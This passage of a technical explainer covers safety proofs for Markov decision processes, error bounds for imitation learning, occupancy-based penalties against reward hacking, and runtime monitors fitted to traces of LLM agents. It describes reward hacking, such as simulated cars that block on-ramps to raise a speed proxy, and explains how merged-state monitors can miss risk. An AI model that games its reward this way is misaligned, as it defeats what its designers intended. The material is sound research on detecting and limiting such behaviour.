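0.03 - o' &= 0.05\,(0.2 - e) + 0.5\,(0.03 - o) + 0.005.
\end{aligned}$$

Every term on the right is non-negative for a vector in the invariant, so both left sides are non-negative too. We can check the identities by comparing coefficients, without testing any vectors.

The algorithm also treats the multipliers, such as 0.25 and 0.05, as unknowns. Comparing coefficients gives equations containing products of unknown multipliers, coefficients and action probabilities. A solver for polynomial constraints over the real numbers then looks for a solution. For the three-state example with C at least 1/4 and a single inequality, this step has 27 constraints and 21 unknowns.

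Any pair of policy and invariant that the algorithm returns is correct. The basic version is also relatively complete, meaning that if a stationary policy and an invariant made of linear inequalities exist, the algorithm finds such a pair once the template has enough inequalities. A search that fails with three inequalities may succeed with four, so failure never proves that the limit is impossible to keep. The algorithm runs in PSPACE, so its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but its running time may grow exponentially.

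A second version allows policies that depend on the vector. Each action probability is a ratio of two linear expressions in the entries of $d$, like the rule $1/(4\,d(A))$ above. Clearing the denominators turns the inductive condition into a polynomial inequality, to which Farkas' lemma doesn't apply. The algorithm instead uses Handelman's theorem, by which any polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded polytope is a non-negative combination of products of the linear expressions that define the polytope. The algorithm has to cap the number of factors in each product, and its inequalities aren't strict, so it may miss solutions, but any it finds are correct.

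Akshay and colleagues tested a prototype on a desktop computer:

| Model | States | Does the agent have a choice? | Inequalities | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state model, B exactly 1/4 | 3 | yes | 3 | 92 | 3 s |
| Chain | 10 | no | 2 | 69 | 10 s |
| Split | 4 | yes | 3 | 60 | 3 s |
| PageRank | 5 | no | 2 | 44 | 3 s |
| Insulin | 5 | no | 2 | 44 | 2 s |

Restarting the solver with a different random seed could change these running times from seconds to hours. To get a consistent time for the first row, the team preset 8 of the 92 unknowns to their correct values. They warn against reading much into the times and present the tests as evidence that the method can produce results at all. They also found that adding facts the solver could have derived itself sped up the search drastically, so better encodings may help a good deal.

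The invariants can be very short. In the ten-state chain, each of the first nine states leads to the next, and the last either stays where it is or returns to the ninth, with probability 1/2 each. All ten states start with probability 1/10, and the last must never fall below that. The solver added only the inequality that the last two states together have probability at least 1/5. Nothing leaves this pair, so its total never falls. At each step, the last state receives all of the ninth's probability and keeps half of its own, so it always has at least half of the pair's total, and so at least 1/10.

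### Targets, repetition and computer programs

The same approach works for other requirements on the sequence of vectors. By 2024 it covered reach-avoid requirements, under which the vector must enter a target set and stay out of a forbidden one. A proof that the vector reaches a target needs a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until it gets there. For example, let a whole fleet of cautious vehicles start at the edge, and let the target be at most 20% at the edge. While the share at the edge is above 20%, it falls by $0.75e - 0.1 + 0.1o$, which is more than 0.05. The fleet therefore reaches the target within 16 steps. (It actually takes two.)

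*Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) extends the method to omega-regular requirements, a large class that includes "again and again" and "eventually always". It pairs the vector with a finite automaton that reads which inequalities hold at each timestep. In the paper's running example, the three-state agent starts with probability 1/3 in each state, and the probability of B must be at least 0.249 infinitely often. Always moving on from A achieves this, since the vectors then converge to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The algorithms are again sound, relatively complete for proofs of the chosen shape, and in PSPACE. They search only for policies based on the current vector and the agent's state, which are enough for safety and reach-avoid but may not be enough for every omega-regular requirement.

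Invariants over vectors can also prove that a program draws random numbers correctly. *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants* (Zilken, Batz and colleagues, 2025) begins with Von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one. The method tosses the biased coin twice, returns the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.4, then in each round the method returns heads with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, returns tails with the same probability, and starts again with probability 0.52. The invariant is that the program has returned heads and tails with equal probability so far. After three rounds, both probabilities are about 0.43. Together with a proof that the program stops with probability 1, the invariant implies that both converge to 1/2.

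Their larger example is the Fast Dice Roller, which uses fair coin tosses to draw a number from 0 to $n-1$. It keeps a range size $v$ and a number $c$, and whenever the loop continues, $c$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $v-1$. For $n = 3$, two tosses give a number from 0 to 3. The program returns 0, 1 or 2, and starts again if it gets 3. Each $n$ gives a different Markov chain. The invariant covers all of them, whereas ordinary model checking can verify only one chain at a time. Zilken and colleagues also prove that their invariants for program loops coincide with those for Markov chains.

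### Keeping the distribution concentrated

All the limits so far were linear. In the 2026 paper, Akshay and colleagues instead require the vector to stay concentrated on few states, as measured by its entropy:

$$-\sum_s d_t(s) \ln d_t(s) \le \gamma.$$

The entropy is 0 if all the mass is in one state, and highest if every state has the same share. The agent may exceed the limit during a warm-up period of $K$ steps.

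Over a single step, a linear program can handle linear limits quickly, but this requirement is still hard because the permitted set isn't convex. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have entropy 0, but their average has the highest entropy possible. Akshay and colleagues use this to encode logical formulas. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, which lead to "true" or "false". Each clause becomes a state with three actions, one for each way of satisfying it. If an assignment satisfies the whole formula, the mass from the clauses can go to the same states as the mass from the variables. If every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied, some of the mass must spread to additional states, which raises the entropy by at least a fixed amount. A fast algorithm that only approximates the lowest achievable entropy to within that amount would therefore give a fast randomised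 algorithm for every problem in NP, which few computer scientists expect to exist.

The search for invariants still works, with a different rule in place of Farkas' lemma for the condition that the invariant lies inside $H$. If the invariant has the form $A d \le b$, where $d$ is a column and $A_s$ is the column of $A$ for state $s$, then the highest entropy of any vector in it equals the minimum over $\lambda \ge 0$ of

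$$b \cdot \lambda + \ln \sum_s e^{-\lambda \cdot A_s}.$$

Any non-negative $\lambda$ gives a valid upper bound and so can serve as a certificate. The cautious vehicle's invariant allows at most 0.2 at the edge and at most 0.03 off the road. Within those limits, entropy is highest at (0.77, 0.2, 0.03), where it is 0.628. The multipliers $\ln(0.77/0.2)$ and $\ln(0.77/0.03)$ give exactly this value as the upper bound, so the vehicle's entropy never exceeds it.

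Randomising between actions can lower the maximum entropy that a distribution reaches over time. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions, one of which spreads the distribution evenly over five states immediately, while the other does so a step later. Either action alone leads to a maximum entropy of $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. Choosing between them with a fair coin reduces the maximum to $\ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln 5$, or about 1.50. Memory can also lower the maximum. In another example, every stationary policy reaches an entropy of at least 0.77 at some timestep, but alternating between two actions keeps it at or below 0.73.

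The prototype searches only for stationary policies and linear invariants, so its answers are upper bounds on the lowest achievable entropy. The results in the paper's table are mixed, although they are described in the text as always within a very small margin of the values computed for comparison. In one three-state model with a warm-up of one step, the prototype found the optimum of 0.679, but in a five-state model it returned 0.693 when the optimum was 0.304.

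## When the model or the policy is only approximately known

So far, the transition probabilities have been given. In practice somebody has to estimate them, and the agent's policy may be an imperfect copy of the one an analyst studied. Another induction over timesteps gives a bound on how far these errors can move the occupancy vector.

### How errors add up

Let $P$ be the transition matrix in the model and $P'$ the true one, and let $d_t$ and $d'_t$ be the vectors they produce from the same start. The total variation distance between two lists of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two lists give to any set of states, so it bounds the error in the mass on $U$. Let $\varepsilon(s)$ be the total variation distance between row $s$ of $P$ and row $s$ of $P'$, and let $e_t$ be the distance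 between $d_t$ and $d'_t$.

The error after one more step has two parts:

$$d'_{t+1} - d_{t+1} = (d'_t - d_t)\,P' + d_t\,(P' - P).$$

The first part is the old error, carried forward. Multiplying by a transition matrix can't make it larger, because each row adds up to 1. The second part is the new error, which is at most the average of the row errors, weighted by $d_t$. Therefore

$$e_{t+1} \;\le\; e_t + \sum_s d_t(s)\,\varepsilon(s).$$

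If no row is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, each step adds at most $\varepsilon$. Since $e_0 = 0$, induction gives $e_t \le t\varepsilon$. Keeping the weights gives a sharper bound:

$$e_n \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \sum_s d_t(s)\,\varepsilon(s).$$

The weights come from the model's own vectors, which the analyst has already computed.

For the cautious vehicle, with "off" absorbing, suppose that correcting at the edge leads off the road with true probability 0.07, not the model's 0.05, and leaves the vehicle at the edge with true probability 0.33, not 0.35. The edge row is wrong by 0.02 and the other rows are right. Over three steps the crude bound is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. Under the model, the vehicle is at the edge with probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.125 at timesteps 0, 1 and 2. These sum to 0.225, so the weighted bound is 0.225 × 0.02 = 0.0045. The true risk is 0.01561 and the model's is 0.01125,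 a difference of 0.00436.

| Error in the risk | 3 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crude bound | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Weighted bound | 0.0045 | 0.070 |
| Actual error | 0.00436 | 0.057 |

The weighted bound is slightly too high because it treats all the misplaced mass as lost. At timestep 1, the error sends an extra 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 off the road, but 7% of that mass would have left the road one step later anyway. Counting only the other 93% gives 0.00186. The error at timestep 2 adds 0.0025, so the total is exactly 0.00436.

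In the original model, where vehicles return to the road, any two rows of the true matrix are at most 0.5 apart, so each step at least halves the old error and then adds at most 0.02 of new error. The error in the occupancy vector therefore never exceeds 0.04, however long the run. Making "off" absorbing removes this halving effect, because probability wrongly moved to "off" stays there.

### Errors in a copied policy

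The same bound applies if the model is right and the policy is wrong, because changing the action probabilities in a state by some total variation distance moves that state's row of $P_\pi$ by at most that distance. This happens in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state.

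Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each timestep, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The weighted bound, with the expert's vectors as weights, gives $e_t \le t\varepsilon$. If being in a bad state costs at most 1 per timestep, the learner's extra cost over $H$ steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} t\varepsilon = \frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

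Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, prove a bound of this kind, which grows with the square of the horizon. They say the problem arises because the learner's own actions determine which states it meets later.

In a small example, an expert driver never leaves the lane. The learner leaves it with probability 0.001 at each step, and then stays outside because the demonstrations contain no example of getting back. Each timestep outside has a cost of 1. The expected cost is 4.89 over 100 steps, compared with the bound of 5.05, and 18.8 over 200 steps. If the learner could return at once, the expected cost over 100 steps would be about 0.1.

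The square comes from adding up costs. In a path-safety problem, where the first unsafe state settles the outcome, the extra risk is at most $H\varepsilon$. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) overlooks a similar distinction. It considers a language model that learns from a teacher model's texts, and gives an error of order $L^2\varepsilon$ for the probabilities of whole texts of $L$ steps. With the teacher's texts as weights, the bound above gives only $L\varepsilon$.

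When errors are measured on the learner's own states, the total extra cost is the sum, over all timesteps, of the extra cost of letting the learner choose one action and then following the expert's policy for the rest of the run. If the expert can always recover from a mistake at an extra cost of at most $\mu$, the total is at most $\mu H \hat\varepsilon$, where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the learner's average error rate on its own states.

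In the lane example, suppose the expert could steer back within one step, so $\mu = 1$. A test on the expert's states finds an error rate of 0.1%. A test on the learner's states finds 4.9%, because a learner outside the lane makes a mistake at every step. The second figure predicts the cost exactly. (The conformal shield faces the same difficulty with its calibration images.)

The DAgger algorithm from 2011 applies this idea to training by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, and training on the answers. This helps only if mistakes can be corrected later in the run. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $\mu$ may be as large as $H$, and the error bound is then again quadratic in $H$.

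### Comparing whole paths

For more than a decade, these results suggested that learning from recorded demonstrations alone was inherently worse over long horizons. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of the gap came from the analysis, by comparing whole paths instead of adding up errors by timestep.

Suppose the expert is deterministic, and let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions. They take the same actions until they first disagree, so that part of the path has the same probability under both. The proof about absorbing unsafe states used the same fact. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the learner's expected total reward is at most $R\rho$ below the expert's.

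The demonstrations also limit $\rho$ directly. Consider a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic candidate policies that includes the expert's. A candidate that disagrees on a share $\rho$ of paths agrees with $n$ independent demonstrations with probability $(1-\rho)^n \le e^{-\rho n}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits all the demonstrations therefore has

$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

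With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.001, regardless of the number of steps in a run. Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound, $8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. Their bound also covers sets that contain randomised policies.

The older analysis used two inequalities that can each be tight, but not for the same learner. A learner's error rate per timestep can be as high as $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ if its mistakes are concentrated on a few paths. A given error rate affects the most paths if each affected path contains exactly one mistake. Combining the two worst cases therefore adds an unnecessary factor of $H$ to the bound.

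The horizon can still enter through the rewards or the number of candidates. For a deterministic expert, the loss of reward is of the following order, leaving out the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the policy at one timestep:

| | Same rule or shared parameters at all timesteps | Separate rule for each timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most $R$ | $R$ | $HR$ |
| Reward up to 1 per timestep | $H$ | $H^2$ |

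Asking the expert for advice on the learner's states still helps in the right-hand column when mistakes are repairable, but for the left-hand column Foster and colleagues prove that it can't help in general. If the expert randomises and rewards come at every timestep, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $H^2$ even in the left-hand column. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the horizon after they rescaled the rewards.

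Comparing whole paths gives a tighter bound than comparing timesteps when mistakes occur together. Suppose 1% of a fleet has a faulty controller that makes a mistake at every step, while the other 99% drive exactly like the expert. The error rate is 1% at each timestep, so the timestep bound on the extra risk is 0.3 after 30 steps. The path bound is 0.01, because only 1% of vehicles ever drive differently from the expert.

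The comparison of paths gives a looser bound than $\mu H \hat\varepsilon$ when mistakes are easy to repair. If every vehicle makes a mistake with probability 0.01 per step, incurs a cost of 1 for it and recovers immediately, the expected cost over 100 steps is 1, which equals $\mu H \hat\varepsilon$. The probability of at least one mistake is 0.634, and the comparison of paths assigns a cost of up to 100 to each run with a mistake, so its bound is 63.

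### What later work adds

Foster and colleagues mostly assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop this assumption and show that the error can again grow with the horizon $H$. Even if some available policy is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, measured by a squared distance between the probabilities of whole paths, training with the logarithmic loss can produce a policy whose squared distance from the expert is of order $H\varepsilon^2$. The data contain enough information to avoid the factor of $H$, but the known method is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no training objective that sums a loss over timesteps can avoid this factor.

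*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) finds the same pattern in experiments where the learner observes only part of the state. The error of behaviour cloning grew strongly with the horizon, and DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments with learners that could represent their experts had found little growth, so the paper suggests that a learner's inability to represent its expert matters more than a shortage of data.

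Noisy demonstrations are another reason to ask the expert for advice. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability $\eta$ at each step, while the learner must compete with the clean expert. With recordings alone, the number of demonstrations must grow like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, because long paths are rarely free of noise. With 20% noise, only about one 31-step path in 1,000 is clean. If the learner can query the noisy expert in states the learner itself reaches, on the order of $H^2$ rounds are enough. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, the paper's method did much better than behaviour cloning at high noise and about as well at low noise.

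All these bounds require the learner to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time. Two steering angles that differ by a thousandth of a degree are different actions, so two deterministic policies that differ by this much have a total variation distance of 1, and the bound is vacuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the errors of smooth, deterministic learners can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Their construction uses two systems that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations, where imitating the expert for one destabilises the other. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that randomise in more complicated ways, avoided the problem.

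### Penalising changes in occupancy

A policy may also move away from a trusted one because training rewards it for doing so. Reward hacking is when a policy scores well on the proxy, the reward its designers wrote down, but badly on what they wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) gives an example from a traffic simulation. The designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed. The trained cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which keeps traffic on the motorway fast and leaves the cars on the ramps standing still.

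A common safeguard penalises a new policy when its action probabilities differ from those of a trusted base policy. This penalty can be small even when the new policy greatly changes where the agent goes. Suppose the base policy leaves its usual route with probability 0.001 per step and never returns, and a new policy leaves with probability 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted share of time away from the route rises from 9% to 50%, although the action probabilities on the route change by only 0.009. Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where slightly smaller doses of insulin take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

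They therefore penalise the difference between the discounted occupancies $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)$, scaled to add up to 1. Their measure is the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

which is large when the new policy often visits something that the base policy rarely does. In the route example, its value for the two positions is 2.02. The same divergence between the action probabilities, averaged over the new policy's time, is only 0.04.

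The penalty has a guarantee. Let $r > 0$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be the new policy's gains in true and proxy reward, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

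To derive the bound, we shift and scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the base policy's occupancy to the new one raises the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the remainder contributes at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy's gain. Subtracting this contribution from the proxy's gain and dividing by $r$ gives the bound. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 2.02$, the proxy has to improve by more than 0.85 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any true improvement.

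The same inequality limits the time spent in danger. The cautious vehicle's discounted occupancy of "off" was about 0.0094 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Any policy within $\chi^2 = 0.1$ of the cautious one has an "off" occupancy of at most $0.0094 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.0094 \times 0.9906}$, or about 0.040.

In large models nobody can compute the occupancies directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the penalty. They compared the methods in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method (higher is better):

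| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on action probabilities (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Penalty on state occupancy ($\chi^2$) | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Penalty on state-action occupancy ($\chi^2$) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
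| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure for comparing action probabilities. Penalising state-action occupancy did better than penalising actions in all four environments, by a wide margin in the glucose environment. Penalising state occupancy alone did worse than the action penalty in the traffic environment. Choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have, although the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

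The fifth environment was a chatbot trained on a reward model learned from human preferences. It answers one prompt at a time and its answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so the two kinds of penalty coincide. The $\chi^2$ version scored 16.94, against 16.81 for KL and 9.16 without a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

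The method optimises against one fixed proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against the worst of all rewards with a given correlation, and reports better worst-case returns.

### Checking against the worst probabilities in a range

If the uncertainty is in the model, a designer can account for it in the safety proof by using an interval model, which gives a range for each transition probability. The inductive inequality from the section on safety bounds must then hold for the worst row of transition probabilities that the ranges allow.

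Suppose correcting at the edge leads to the centre with probability 0.55 to 0.65, back to the edge with probability 0.30 to 0.40, and off the road with probability 0.03 to 0.07. We find the worst row by starting with the lower ends, which add up to 0.88, and giving the remaining 0.12 to the states with the lowest weights first. "Off" gets 0.04, which brings it to its maximum, and the edge gets the other 0.08, so the worst row is (0.55, 0.38, 0.07).

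The old weights (1, 0.93, 0) cope badly with this row. The constant $c$ falls from 0.993 to 0.971, and the bound on the 30-step risk rises from 0.190 to 0.581. Lowering the weight of the edge to 0.9 gives

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99, \qquad \frac{0.55 + 0.38 \times 0.9}{0.9} \approx 0.991,$$

so $c = 0.99$ and the bound is 0.260. The exact worst case within the ranges is 0.247. Adding the weighted error bound to the original model's risk would give only 0.352, since that bound doesn't use the separate limit on the probability of "off".

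The proof applies to each state and action separately at each step, so it still holds if the true probabilities change during the run, as long as they stay within their ranges. If the ranges come from data, they must all be correct at once. For example, if each of five ranges is wrong with probability at most 1%, all five are correct with probability at least 95%.

### Estimating the risk from runs

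A tester can also skip the matrix and count failures in complete runs. If each run fails with probability $p$, then $N$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit after $N$ runs without a failure:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

For 100 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.0295, and the approximation gives 0.03. When the number of runs $N$ is large, one failure raises the limit to about $4.7/N$, and two raise it to about $6.3/N$.

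This method needs no Markov assumption or list of states, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it suits agents with a long memory. Rare failures require many runs, since an upper limit of one in a million on the failure probability takes three million clean runs. The result applies only to the policy, starting conditions and horizon tested.

The tester must fix $N$ in advance and count every batch. A policy with a true risk of $3/N$ has about a 5% chance of passing one batch of $N$ runs, but a tester who runs up to 20 batches has about a 64% chance of seeing it pass at least once.

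Runs in a simulator measure the simulator's risk. If the real edge row is (0.6, 0.33, 0.07) and the simulator uses (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), more runs bring the 30-step risk estimate closer to 0.176, but the true risk is 0.233. The weighted error bound can account for this gap if the tester knows a limit on the error in each row.

### Models fitted to the traces of AI agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds a small Markov model from recorded runs of agents that use a large language model, which choose actions by generating text. A domain expert picks a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is one state. The program estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions between states in the recorded runs. While the agent runs, a monitor calculates the probability that the agent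 will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

In a simulated household, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the task completions that the agent achieved without a monitor. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lost more completed tasks. In simulated driving, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

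The counts can be small. In the household example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions from one state, or 16.8%, with a rough 95% interval of 11% to 22%. Transitions that never occurred are a greater concern for safety. ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the domain rules allow, so none gets probability zero. With a constant of 1 and four allowed transitions, one that never occurred in 184 observations gets 1/188, or about 0.5%. The 95% upper limit on its true probability is 1.6%, about three times as high, so this correction alone doesn't make the model cautious.

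*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains with two kinds of absorbing state, success and failure, to the traces of agents from seven software frameworks. The fitted chain gives the probability of success by each timestep, which the paper uses to derive common benchmark scores, such as the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The predicted and observed times to success did not differ significantly in a statistical test for any framework. This does not establish that the states are Markov, because different processes can have the same distribution of times to success.

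Merging states can hide risk even when the overall figures look right. Suppose an analyst records only whether the cautious vehicle is on or off the road. In long traces, 10/75 of the timesteps on the road are at the edge, so the fitted chance of leaving the road on the next step is 0.05 × 10/75 = 1/150. The prediction for 30 steps is 0.182, close to the true 0.176. But the merged model gives the same risk wherever the vehicle is on the road:

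| Risk over the next three steps | Full model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| From the centre | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| From the edge | 0.077 | 0.020 |

A monitor with a 5% threshold would warn at the edge if it used the full model, but would never warn if it used the merged one. More data wouldn't help, because the merged figure is already the correct average. ProbGuard's bound on sampling error has the same limitation, because it concerns how well the counts estimate the chain's probabilities and can't show that the chosen facts are sufficient.

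The average also depends on the policy that produced the traces. For a driver who always goes fast in the centre and corrects at the edge, the chance of leaving the road is 1/20 per step, 7.5 times the merged model's figure. An update to the agent or interventions by the monitor can therefore make a merged model wrong even if the environment hasn't changed.

Merging states can also hide memory. The hurried vehicle goes fast in the centre only if it has just come from the edge. It then has a 5% chance of leaving the road on the next step, and otherwise the chance is zero, but a model with a single "centre" state averages the two. An analyst can check for this by grouping the recorded transitions out of each state by the previous state. If the frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, the state needs splitting. The test only detects memory that shows up in the recorded data, and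 an agent that acts on a long text history may depend on something nobody recorded.
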